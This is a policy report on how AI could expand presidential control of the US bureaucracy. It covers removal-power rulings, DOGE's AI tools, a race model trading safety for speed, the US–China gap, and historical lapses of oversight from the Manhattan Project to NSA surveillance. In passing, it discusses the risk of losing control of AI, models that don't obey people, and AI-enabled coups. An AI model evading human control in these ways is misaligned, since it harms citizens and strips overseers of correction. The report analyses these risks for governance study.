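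The ruling doesn't settle whether lower-ranking officials can still be protected from being fired. Gillian Metzger, a Columbia law professor, told the ABA Journal that its language is "extraordinarily broad", though older precedents still protect many employees. A federal judge soon relied on one of them, an 1886 case, to rule that Congress may still protect lower-ranking officers. The plaintiff was Mary Comans, whom the administration had fired as finance chief of the federal disaster agency (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth (2026), in *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter*).

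Federal employees may find it harder to challenge their firing in court. Most must first appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, whose members the president can now fire. Baker and colleagues describe the board's decision that it can't hear an appeal from anyone the agency can label an inferior officer and fire under Article II. The case involved two immigration judges, who work for the Justice Department and could be important to any plan for mass deportation. *Keeping Our Eyes On the Prize* (Ricketts, 2026) reported that an appeals court was due to hear their challenge before the end of December 2026. On December 4, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge* (Wagner, 2026) reported that another such case could go ahead.

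AI and the president's power to fire officials would strengthen each other. The threat of dismissal works poorly when the president can't tell who is stalling, and software that reads everyone's messages could help the president find out.

Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the ruling, suggested that Congress might never have given these commissions so much power had it known that presidents would control them. The commissions still have that power even though the assumption behind it no longer holds. The same is true of the harsh penalties for visa overstays, which Congress expected officials to use sparingly. Congress would probably need enough votes to override a veto to take the commissions' power back.

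### What agencies have already done

Accounts of the best-known case conflict. In February 2025, federal employees received an email telling them to list what they had done in the past week. The email was part of a campaign by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team led by Elon Musk. Three sources told NBC that a language model would process the replies to determine whether each job was "mission-critical", according to NBC Bay Area's *DOGE will use AI to assess the responses of federal workers*. Musk denied it, writing "No LLM needed here", The Daily Beast reported. Rozenshtein's lecture states as fact that AI sorted the replies, but six weeks later Rozenshtein told Goldsmith that this claim relied on press reports and that it was unclear how far DOGE got.

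In April 2025, Reuters reported that DOGE was using AI to look for anti-Trump sentiment in staff communications, and that the Environmental Protection Agency was already using the technology. If true, this would be close to what Rozenshtein fears, but the report relied on two unnamed people, and DOGE did not answer questions from Fortune (2025).

There is better evidence from the Department of Veterans Affairs, because ProPublica obtained the code and prompts that DOGE used to pick out contracts to cancel. Trump had ordered a review of all the department's contracts within 30 days. Experts found serious flaws in the tool, including its use of older, general-purpose models unsuited to the task. Sahil Lavingia, who wrote the tool, said a human reviewed every contract before it was canceled, but many staff couldn't see who made the final decision.

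According to Tech Policy Press, the Army confirmed to Wired that it was using CamoGPT, a tool that reportedly searched its records for references to diversity programmes. This is a small but fairly clear example of AI being used to apply a president's priorities across a large organisation.

These cases show that officials were willing to use fairly crude AI tools in this way, but not that the tools gave the president much more control. None of them shows that AI decided by itself whom to fire or what to cancel.

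### The case for central control

Voters elect the president but not the bureaucracy, so an agency that ignores a president's lawful instructions is not obviously more democratic than one that follows them. Goldsmith pointed out that Thomas Jefferson and Franklin Roosevelt also wanted more control over the bureaucracy, and asked why control through AI should count as dictatorship if the AI follows the law. The Supreme Court majority reasons similarly that officials answer to the president, who answers to the people.

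Consistent enforcement could also be fairer. Officials with discretion can favour people they like, and two people who break the same rule may get very different treatment. Rozenshtein accepts that AI might treat identical cases the same way and make fewer mistakes than people, which could help the government meet its duties of equal protection and due process.

But a consistent system can repeat the same mistake, and at this scale even a small error rate affects many people. Rozenshtein puts the best facial recognition at over 99.9% accuracy. A system that was right 99.9% of the time and checked 50 million people would get about 50,000 of them wrong. Those people would need someone with the time and authority to correct the mistake, and a government that had automated the work to save staff might not have kept enough employees to do so.

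The democratic argument works best for decisions the president actually makes. If a model infers the president's view on wetland permits, voters can blame the president for the result, but the president never considered the question. DiNapoli asks whether Article II requires presidents to use their own judgment. Justice Department opinions already hold that some decisions, such as whether to approve a bill, belong to the president alone.

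Rozenshtein replied to Goldsmith mainly by imagining the same power in the hands of the other party. Policy could swing wildly after each election, and a balance between the president, Congress and career officials may express the public's will better. Rozenshtein also said that nobody is sure how to build an AI that follows the law, or how far the Constitution would let Congress require the executive branch to use one.

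## Does racing a rival weaken checks at home?

A president who wants fewer limits on the government's use of AI can argue that the limits help China. Oversight takes time, because a court has to hear both sides and a congressional committee has to find and question witnesses. It also spreads information, because judges, legislators and journalists can't check a programme they know nothing about. A foreign spy might learn whatever they learn. Two governments may therefore drop their checks for fear that the other will, even though both would like to keep them.

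This pressure should grow as the leader's advantage shrinks and as the rivals fear each other more. A small mathematical model shows how strong it could get.

### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

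Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the leader's advantage Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ, so its AI would work with a probability of just under s − Δ. If it stays behind, it can expect s(1 − e) from the leader's AI. Overtaking doesn't pay as long as

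s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader can therefore afford s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of s = 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, s rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50%. At that lower enmity, doubling the lead to 0.4 would remove the risk entirely, but at an enmity of 1 it would still leave a 60% chance. The leader wins in all these cases, and it gives up safety only to stop the other team from gambling on an even less safe AI.

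Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams whose capabilities are set at random. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and enmity is 1, their formulas give a 67% chance of disaster with two teams and 83% with five. The two-team figure drops to 50% if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, because teams take bigger risks when they know the race is close. That seems to favour secrecy, though Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

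### From safety to oversight

The model concerns technical safety, meaning whether an AI does what its builders intended. It applies to courts, Congress and elections only by analogy.

The analogy helps explain why officials dislike a limit that binds only their own side. Suppose a law holds the leader to a safety level of s = 0.5 when the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 1. The other team can now win with a safety level just under 0.3. The chance of disaster falls from 80% to about 70%, but the leader loses a race it would have won, which is as bad for it as a disaster at this level of enmity. With a lead of 0.5, the same law would leave the leader no worse off. A constitutional constraint resembles this law because officials can't relax it when the race gets close, which gives them a strong motive to get around it.

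The analogy is poor on who gets hurt because, in the model, a disaster is as bad for the winner as for everyone else. When a government drops its checks, citizens and political opponents bear most of the harm, while the officials who made the decision gain power. Those officials may therefore want to drop more oversight than the race gives them reason to.

The model also assumes that each gain in safety slows development by the same amount, but some oversight causes almost no delay. An inspector can audit a system that the army is already using, and a classified briefing for a few members of Congress need not reveal much to a rival. Fear of losing the race is a much better argument against a six-month review than against such an audit or briefing.

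### Must a democracy win first?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that it must in *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. The essay uses "superintelligence" in the older sense of AI far more capable than any human, not as the US government's new name for all AI.

Aschenbrenner compares the stakes to the Gulf War. A US-led coalition whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in 100 hours of ground fighting and lost only 292 of its own people. Superintelligent researchers could fit decades of military progress into a few years, so a country that had them a year or more before its rival might win as easily. If that country were a dictatorship, its ruler could replace soldiers and police with obedient robots and never again have to fear a coup or revolt.

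Aschenbrenner also thinks a long lead is the best hope for safety. A country two years ahead could stop for six months to make sure its systems were under control, but a country two months ahead couldn't. Δ has a similar effect in the model. Aschenbrenner considers a treaty too unstable while the race is tight, because a country that cheated could gain a decisive advantage within months. He thinks the US should offer China a deal once it is clear that the US will win.

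A later essay in the series, *IV. The Project*, predicts that the US government will take charge of superintelligence, and argues that this is safer than leaving it to company executives who might be able to overthrow the government. Aschenbrenner writes that courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained the government for hundreds of years, while AI companies' special governance structures collapsed at their first test. He says Congress should be involved, and that perhaps the Senate should confirm the project's key officials.

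Aschenbrenner gives a good reason not to leave superintelligence to a chief executive, but a weaker reason to think the existing checks would survive. Generals can refuse illegal orders because they are people, and his own account of dictatorship describes what happens when obedient robots replace them. He admits that hardly anyone has worked out how the checks and balances would function. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that the traditional checks were not designed for the concentration of power a national project would bring. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, doubt more generally that a state that won the race could count on staying stable at home.

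*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that winning the race would probably undermine the democracy it was supposed to protect. The paper assumes for the sake of argument that superintelligence would let one country defeat any other. In that case, the few people who controlled it could also overpower everyone else in their own country. Those people might be the leaders of a company, the head of a government project or part of the national security establishment. A race makes this worse because the builders have to work quickly and in secret, so the public would have no say in what limits the system should respect.

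The argument depends on AI giving one country a sudden and overwhelming military advantage. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that if AI improved armies gradually, other countries could probably keep up. Countries would then have less reason to race, and there would be less danger that a small group could overpower everyone at home. But a president could still use ordinary AI to watch opponents or control the bureaucracy.

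### Restraint or sabotage

Katzke and Futerman think a race is avoidable. They model it as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to race only if the other does. In their example, both countries get a payoff of 10 if they both hold back and 1 if they both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too.

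These numbers are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. If racing alone were worth 9, the chance would have to be more than one in two. If it were worth more than 10, a country would do better to race whatever the other did. Much of the disagreement with Aschenbrenner is about the payoff from racing alone. Someone who expects an American victory to secure freedom for a century will value it more highly than someone who expects it to end in war, loss of control or despotism.

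They also disagree about whether either country could tell if the other was cheating. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could distinguish a superintelligence project from civilian AI. That is doubtful as long as companies build the strongest models and sell them to civilians.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose relying on deterrence rather than victory or trust. Under "mutual assured AI malfunction", each power threatens to sabotage any rival project that looks like a bid for dominance. Measures could start with spying and hacking and escalate to missile strikes on data centers. They argue that AI superpowers are already in this position because nobody can fully protect a huge data center.

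Hendrycks and colleagues fear that, without some restraint, officials would accept a risk of 10% or more of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. They report that the physicist Arthur Compton, by comparison, would accept only a three-in-a-million risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

If deterrence worked, speed alone couldn't win the race, and officials would have less reason to skip oversight. But intelligence agencies would have to run much of the deterrence in secret, where Congress and the courts have the most trouble monitoring the executive. Deterrence could also become unstable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, only the threat of a missile attack would be left.

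### Openness as an advantage

Some people think a democracy competes better by staying open. In *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, the political scientist Allison Stanger (2026) argues that the United States can beat China at building the best models but not at centralisation. An authoritarian government already concentrates power and faces no political consequences at home for doing so, but it can't copy a pluralist system without losing control.

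Stanger's examples suggest that public involvement can be quick. In 2024, Taiwan asked 447 citizens to discuss online how platforms should handle deepfake investment scams, and within months the government had put their concerns into law. But fraudulent adverts are much easier to debate in public than a military system whose details would help an enemy.

In *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal sees the Communist Party's stable control over China's technology companies as an advantage for the country. He doesn't want Washington to copy that control, because a US government that overreached or politicised its dealings with AI companies could slow innovation and make other countries distrust American technology. If so, some limits on the president would help the United States compete.

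### How close are the United States and China?

Most estimates put the American lead over China at several months. Epoch AI, a research group, found that every model at the top of its capability index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

Estimates of how far China trails the US in AI moved in both directions during 2026. In May, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that China's DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind and that the gap was widening. An independent index showed a fairly steady gap, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. CAISI later found that another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025.

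In July, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four to seven months behind, down from an estimated six to ten months for most of 2025 (NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*). By late November, the gap may have grown to as much as nine months, as Chinese companies struggled with export controls and a crackdown on training models on the outputs of American ones (Ahmed, 2026, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*).

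Other figures suggest there is hardly any gap. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed", with the top American model ahead by 2.7% in March (Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. But a percentage difference in scores depends heavily on the test and is a poor measure of how long it would take to catch up.

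The United States has a clearer advantage in resources. Segal puts its share of the world's AI computing performance at about 75% in May 2025, compared with 15% for China. Business Today reports that American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, more than 20 times the Chinese figure, although the comparison leaves out much of what the Chinese state spends.

The model comparisons cover only systems that outsiders can test, so the true gap could be larger or smaller. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic offered its most capable model to only about 50 vetted partners, according to Stanger.

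A lead of four to nine months is much closer to Aschenbrenner's two months than to two years, and a six-month pause could use up most or all of it. The United States therefore doesn't have the long lead that, in Aschenbrenner's best argument for racing, would leave time for caution. To try to build one, it would first have to move even faster, and China might not fall further behind.

### Do officials use the race to resist oversight?

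Racing a rival does weaken checks at home, at least the checks on companies. *Please don't win the AI race* quotes a speech in which Donald Trump declared that America will win the AI race. In his December 2025 order against state AI laws, Trump argued that American companies must be free from cumbersome regulation to win. After the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached the top of a well-known coding leaderboard in July 2026, David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, responded that the United States couldn't risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation, NDTV reported.

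This doesn't prove that the race caused the resistance. Officials who dislike regulation for economic reasons would find competition with China a convenient argument anyway. These statements are also about rules for companies, so they are only indirect evidence about limits on the government itself.

The U.S. government has still taken some precautions during the race. In June 2026, when the Chinese model GLM-5.2 impressed Silicon Valley by matching some of the abilities of a leading American model, the administration was still debating how to release two of Anthropic's models because of safety and national security concerns (Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026)). In September, the U.S. and Chinese governments were both voicing concern about AI's risks even as China closed the gap, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

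But the public has little role in these precautions. Under Trump's order of June 2, 2026, AI companies can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of early access to certain frontier models. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified process. Stanger reports that officials showed the detailed framework privately to a handful of companies in August and will not publish it. Stanger compares this to China, where the internet regulator reviews models before release and negotiates the real terms in private with a few favoured companies.

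The American framework is voluntary, an important difference, and early access could help officials find models that don't obey people. There are also good reasons to keep some tests for dangerous capabilities secret. But voters can't judge whether officials apply the rules fairly if they can't read them, so the framework could make models more obedient while doing little to make officials accountable.

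Some supporters of the race share this concern. In April 2026, a security commentator writing for Fox News approved of the pace of American investment but warned that "urgency is precisely when guardrails disappear". The commentator feared that thousands of small decisions made for speed might leave the United States with a system of control like China's. The commentator called on Congress to set binding standards for human oversight of automated decisions about citizens.

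In the model, a longer lead lets the leader take more care. But the AI dominance policy doesn't define what would count as winning, so officials can cite China as a reason to avoid oversight whether the gap is four months or 14.

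## What happened to checks in earlier national security drives?

Before the AI race, American officials had long argued that oversight would help an enemy. During the Second World War, they built the atomic bomb without telling most of Congress. In 1952, President Truman took over the steel industry to keep weapons flowing to the Korean War. Intelligence agencies spied on Americans for much of the Cold War, and again after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Courts or Congress eventually stopped some of these actions. The same institutions are supposed to restrain the use of AI, so it matters how long they took to act and what prompted them.

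### Hiding the bomb from Congress

In late 1942, Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, told President Franklin Roosevelt that an atomic bomb would cost about $400 million. Bush warned that defending the request before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy", and advised Roosevelt to ask for money he could spend at his own discretion. *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (Wellerstein, 2011) points out that fear of the Nazis led officials to keep secrets from Congress, which was supposed to oversee them. The bomb eventually cost about $2 billion, five times Bush's estimate.

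At first, officials paid for the Manhattan Project partly with money that Congress had approved for the Army Corps of Engineers. By 1944 they needed more, and Congress approved $800 million for the bomb under the heading "expediting production". In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, the reporter Catie Edmondson says only seven or eight legislators knew what the money was for. One senator got a call an hour before the secret briefing, with instructions not to tell even his staff where he was going. Edmondson read the floor debates and found no questions about the item.

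More members of Congress knew something about the project than this suggests. Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, had told House subcommittees in closed sessions that a highly secret project needed large sums. One subcommittee learned it had already cost $1.2 billion. The project employed 120,000 people, and members heard about it from their constituents. But they didn't know what it was, so they couldn't judge whether it was worth the money.

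Some members of Congress tried to find out about the Manhattan Project. The War Department refused to let a Senate committee on wartime waste, chaired by Harry Truman, visit a plant in Washington state. Representative Albert Engel, a Republican from Michigan, threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson (1945), in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, saying this should satisfy him "for the time being". Engel and a few colleagues eventually toured the site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

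Congress voted for the Manhattan Project's money, as the Constitution requires, but the vote did almost nothing to limit the project. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) describes the project as a template for secret programmes after the war, with hidden budgets and minimal notice to Congress.

### What Congress took back

The bombing of Hiroshima made the secret bomb programme public, and within a year Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which transferred the programme from the Army to a commission of five civilians. The Senate had to approve them, and the president could remove them for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress probably couldn't stop a president from firing the members of a similar AI commission at will.

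The act also created a joint committee of nine senators and nine representatives. No more than five members from each chamber could belong to the same party. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and the committee could subpoena witnesses and documents. Before the commission could license any commercial use of atomic energy, it had to send Congress a report and wait 90 days. These rules gave Congress much more oversight than the earlier phone call to one senator had.

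But the act also made much of the wartime secrecy permanent. It defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, whoever had produced it, unless the commission decided that publication was safe. Anyone who passed it on with intent to injure the United States could be sentenced to death. The commission owned all fissionable material and nearly all the plants that could make it in quantity. Congress could also approve money that the commission accounted for only by certifying the spending itself.

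Eighteen well-informed members of Congress were a much better check than none, but voters still depended on what those members chose to tell them. The committee also had a stake in the technology. Stanford's *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* credits it with a significant role in encouraging peaceful uses of atomic energy before the committee ended in 1977.

### How the president came to control launches alone

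The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 didn't specify who could order a nuclear attack. President Truman had not personally issued the order to bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The secretary of war approved it, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, later described Truman's part as "one of noninterference". On August 10, 1945, the day after the Nagasaki bombing, Groves reported that another bomb would soon be ready. The Army's chief of staff replied that nobody was to drop it on Japan "without express authority from the President". Truman told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible.

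Truman wanted to restrain the military, and said in 1948 that he didn't want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop a bomb. Civilian custody of nuclear weapons gave him a physical way to prevent that. According to President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, he never let the armed forces hold more than nine complete weapons.

The formal rule that only the president can authorise a nuclear attack came from inside the executive branch. In May 1948, the secretary of the Army asked who could authorise an atomic attack, and suggested that the military chiefs might do so on their own. That September, a National Security Council paper, NSC-30, left the decision to the president. In November 1950, the White House announced that "by law" only the president could authorise the bomb's use, but there was no such law. The Carnegie Endowment (2018)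 notes that neither the Constitution nor any specific statute settles whether a president can launch nuclear weapons alone.

The physical check then disappeared. By January 1961 the military held about 90% of a stockpile of more than 18,000 weapons, and President Dwight Eisenhower had authorised some commanders in advance to use them in certain circumstances. Later presidents tightened control but kept the final decision for themselves. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) finds that the main argument for sole authority has changed completely. Truman wanted to prevent the use of nuclear weapons, whereas today's defenders say that only one decision-maker can respond fast enough.

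John F. Kennedy said in 1962 that there was no logical reason for the president to have this power and that "history had given him" it. In a poll that Knight-Boyle cites, 61% of Americans were uncomfortable with it. Congress has never taken it away, and a ban on AI launching nuclear weapons would leave it in place. A rule can therefore last for decades after the problem it was meant to solve has changed, especially if the person it gives power to would have to agree to end it.

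### The steel seizure

In April 1952, the steelworkers' union was about to strike while the United States was fighting in Korea. President Truman ordered Charles Sawyer, the secretary of commerce, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Truman could instead have used the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 to delay the strike for 80 days. But Congress had passed that law over his veto, unions disliked it, and the steelworkers had already postponed their strike for longer than that.

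The steel companies sued, and 55 days after Truman's order the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) that the seizure was unlawful. Justice Hugo Black wrote that Congress makes the laws, and no law authorised this seizure. Congress had considered giving presidents that power in 1947 and decided not to.

The ruling was less sweeping than the vote suggests. All five justices who agreed with Black wrote their own opinions. According to Fisher's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube CO. v. Sawyer 343 U.S. 579 (1952)*, only Black and William O. Douglas insisted that a president needs specific authority from the Constitution or a statute. The other four in the majority left more room for a president to act in an emergency.

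The opinion that lawyers now use most is by Robert Jackson, who as Roosevelt's attorney general had defended the seizure of an aircraft factory in 1941. Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, wrote that undefined presidential powers hold "practical advantages and grave dangers". He sorted presidential actions into three categories:

- **Congress has authorised the action.** The president's power is at its greatest, because it includes whatever Congress can delegate.
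- **Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden it.** This is a "zone of twilight", where the result may depend on events more than on legal theory.
- **Congress has expressly or implicitly forbidden it.** The president's power is at its lowest, and the action is lawful only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category, because Congress had laid down other ways to deal with such disputes.

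Truman thought the *Youngstown* ruling was wrong and that a strike would endanger soldiers, but he returned the mills the same day. The workers then went on strike for more than seven weeks. The case is unusually good evidence that a constitutional constraint can hold, because the president obeyed it even though he had to give up something he believed he needed in a war.

The companies had several advantages. Truman had acted in public, so they knew at once what to challenge. They could afford excellent lawyers, and the court could decide the case without second-guessing generals or examining secret evidence.

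### When the court did not stop a president

Those advantages were mostly missing eight years earlier. In February 1942, Roosevelt authorised the Army to exclude people from parts of the country. The Army forced more than 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, out of their homes on the West Coast and into camps. Fred Korematsu, a citizen born in California, refused to leave and was convicted.

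In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction 6 to 3. The majority accepted that military authorities feared an invasion and had judged the removal urgent. According to the Institute for Justice's *Korematsu v. United States (1944)*, later research showed that the government had misled the court with evidence it knew was unreliable.

A change of judges doesn't fully explain the difference between Korematsu in 1944 and Youngstown in 1952. Black wrote the main opinion in both, and Douglas and Felix Frankfurter also voted for the government in the first and against it in the second. One clear difference is that Congress had supported Roosevelt's policy, making it a crime in March 1942 to disobey the Army's exclusion orders. That would put the policy in the strongest of Jackson's categories of presidential power. But those categories only describe how power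 is divided between the president and Congress. When both agree to violate someone's rights, a court has to protect that person from both, and the Supreme Court failed to do that in 1944.

In his *Korematsu* dissent, Jackson warned that the court's approval would lie around like a "loaded weapon" for any official with a plausible claim of urgent need. But he also doubted whether civilian courts could hold military commanders to constitutional limits in wartime. Barrett (2005) examines this part of the dissent.

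On the same day, in *Ex parte Endo*, the court ruled that the government could not keep detaining a citizen whose loyalty it accepted. The Army had announced one day earlier that it would let most people return to the coast. By then, nearly three years had passed and the war was going well. A judge did not throw out Korematsu's conviction until 1983. In 2018 the Supreme Court declared that the 1944 decision had been wrong, in the same ruling that accepted a president's national security reasons for a travel ban.

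### Spying on Americans

The government hid most of its Cold War domestic spying, so the people it targeted could rarely sue. In December 1974, *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had been spying on Americans at home. The Watergate scandal had just forced President Richard Nixon to resign, and trust in the government was low. Within weeks, the Senate voted 82 to 4 to set up an investigation under Senator Frank Church.

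The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) found that agencies had investigated many people not suspected of any crime and had collected information about their politics and private lives. The CIA opened nearly a quarter of a million letters between 1953 and 1973. The National Security Agency obtained millions of private telegrams from 1947 to 1975 under a secret arrangement with three telegraph companies. The FBI tried to break up political groups and to destroy the reputation of Martin Luther King Jr. The committee called some of these tactics "unworthy of a democracy", in a passage quoted by Alpha History.

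Congress responded with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978. To wiretap someone in the United States for foreign intelligence, the government generally had to show a special court that the target was probably a foreign power or its agent. This brought judges into an area that presidents had controlled, but the court met in secret and heard only the government's side.

After September 11, 2001, Congress and the president both loosened the limits. The Patriot Act, passed within seven weeks, made it easier to use FISA in criminal investigations and to demand business records. President George W. Bush also secretly authorised the NSA to intercept some international calls and collect phone records in bulk without FISA court orders. In 2004, senior Justice Department officials prepared to resign over part of the programme, and within days Bush agreed to change it. The public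 knew nothing about this internal check at the time.

*The New York Times* revealed the warrantless wiretapping in December 2005. In 2008, Congress legalised much of it. A new part of FISA, Section 702, let the government target foreigners abroad without individual warrants, even when they were talking to Americans. The same law gave immunity from lawsuits to phone companies that had helped. Disclosure can therefore lead Congress to write a disputed practice into law instead of tightening the limits on it.

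The phone records programme continued with the FISA court's approval. *USA Today* had reported in 2006 that the NSA was collecting such records, but the government would not confirm it. In February 2013, the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government was likely to intercept their communications. Four months later, Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked a secret court order requiring Verizon to hand over its customers' call records every day, which gave those customers the proof they needed to sue.

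A federal oversight board concluded in 2014 that the phone records had not made a concrete difference to any counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. In May 2015, an appeals court ruled that the Patriot Act had never authorised the programme. The relevant section expired on June 1 after the Senate failed to agree in time. The next day, Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which left the records with the phone companies and required officials to request them by specific search terms. The act also let outside lawyers argue before the FISA court in some cases, but it made few changes to Section 702.

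The expiry date had helped. When Congress can't agree, the president's powers usually stay as they are. Here, disagreement would have ended a power the executive wanted to keep, so the power's supporters had to compromise.

### How long the checks took

| Government action | What limited it | What prompted the limit | Time from the start | Time from clear public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
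| Secret bomb project | Congress (1946 act) | Hiroshima and the end of the war | Under 4 years | 1 year |
| Sole launch authority | Nothing so far | – | 78 years and counting | 76 years and counting |
| Steel seizure | Supreme Court | Companies' lawsuit | 55 days | 55 days |
| Removal of Japanese Americans | Supreme Court, in part | Detainee's lawsuit | Nearly 3 years | Nearly 3 years |
| Cold War domestic spying | Congress (FISA) | Press reports and a Senate inquiry | About 31 years | Under 4 years |
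| Bulk phone records | Appeals court and Congress | Snowden's leak | Nearly 14 years | 2 years |

Secrecy accounts for much of the delay. Once the facts were clear, Congress took between one and four years to legislate on the bomb and surveillance. But publicity wasn't enough to help Japanese Americans quickly, or to change who can launch nuclear weapons. The table also covers only famous cases, so it omits any secret programme that has never come to light.

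### Does the comparison work for AI?

The atomic bomb is the most common comparison for AI, and in some ways the worst. The government owned the bomb, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 relied on controlling fissile material, which was scarce and could be produced only in huge plants. Frontier AI models, by contrast, are built by private companies and sold to the public, and anyone who steals a model can copy it. More than a billion people use AI, so officials couldn't hide its existence as they hid the Manhattan Project, but they could still hide what the most capable models can do or what agencies use them for.

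Private ownership of AI could strengthen or weaken checks on the government. An AI company that objects to a government order has money, lawyers and an obvious injury, much as the steel companies did. A company that wants to please the government is more like the telegraph companies, which gave it their customers' messages for decades. In that case the customers need protection, and they may not know that anything has happened.

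Civilian use of AI gives more people a reason to care how it is controlled than nuclear weapons did, since most Americans never came across a nuclear weapon. Someone wrongly denied benefits or wrongfully arrested because of AI can sue, go to the press or complain to their representative. But they may find it hard to prove that AI was responsible, much as people who suspected they were under surveillance couldn't prove it before Edward Snowden's leaks.

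Exposing secret programmes also depended on people inside them. Reporters had sources in the agencies, Snowden had access to NSA files, and Justice Department lawyers could threaten to resign. Even the Manhattan Project led to more than 1,500 leak investigations. If AI agents do most of the work in a future programme, fewer people will be able to expose it, and disclosure could take longer than it did in the Cold War.

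AI also moves faster than any of these checks except the one in *Youngstown*. The two years between Snowden's leak and the USA FREEDOM Act are more than three times as long as the average American lead over China in AI. The abuses that the Church Committee found left elections and courts standing, so they could still be corrected after 30 years. An AI-enabled coup might leave no institution able to correct it.

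Congress reclaimed some control of the atomic bomb after the United States had won the war, and the court ruled for detainees when victory was near. The AI dominance policy has no defined end, so a Congress that waits for the race to end before restoring oversight could wait indefinitely.

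## What legal powers does the US government have over AI models?

No federal statute requires a licence to release a frontier model or sets out how an official could order one withdrawn. Yet in June 2026, a letter from the secretary of commerce led Anthropic to switch off two of the world's most capable models within hours. The secretary relied on export control law, which exists mainly to keep sensitive technology away from foreign militaries. A president could also try to control AI companies through the Defense Production Act or emergency economic powers. Congress wrote all three laws before anyone sold a frontier model, so officials and judges have to work out how they apply to AI.

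### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, early in the Korean War, so that the president could direct industry towards military needs. Its best-known power lets the president make a company accept a defence contract and fill it before other customers' orders. Anyone who wilfully disobeys can go to prison for up to a year. The original act also let the president requisition property if certain conditions were met. The government admitted it hadn't met them when Truman seized the steel mills. Congress let the requisition power lapse in 1953.

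The government could probably use the Defense Production Act to have its orders filled first when it buys computing power or a model that a company already sells. It is less clear whether it could make a company supply something new. Commerce Department regulations let a company reject a priority order for an item it doesn't supply. An AI company could argue that a model without its usual safeguards is an item it doesn't supply, and the government could reply that it is the same model with different settings. The Pentagon's threat to use the act against Anthropic, in a dispute over military use, raised this question.

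The act also lets the president demand information from companies. Joe Biden relied on this power in his October 2023 order on AI, which required developers of the largest models to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results. Critics thought this went beyond what a law about production was meant to allow, but Trump revoked the order before any court ruled on whether it did. Another president could try to impose the same reporting requirements without asking Congress.

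Most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, which it has done dozens of times. The expiry date gives Congress some leverage, as it did with the bulk collection of phone records, but only if enough members are willing to let the powers lapse.

### Emergency economic powers

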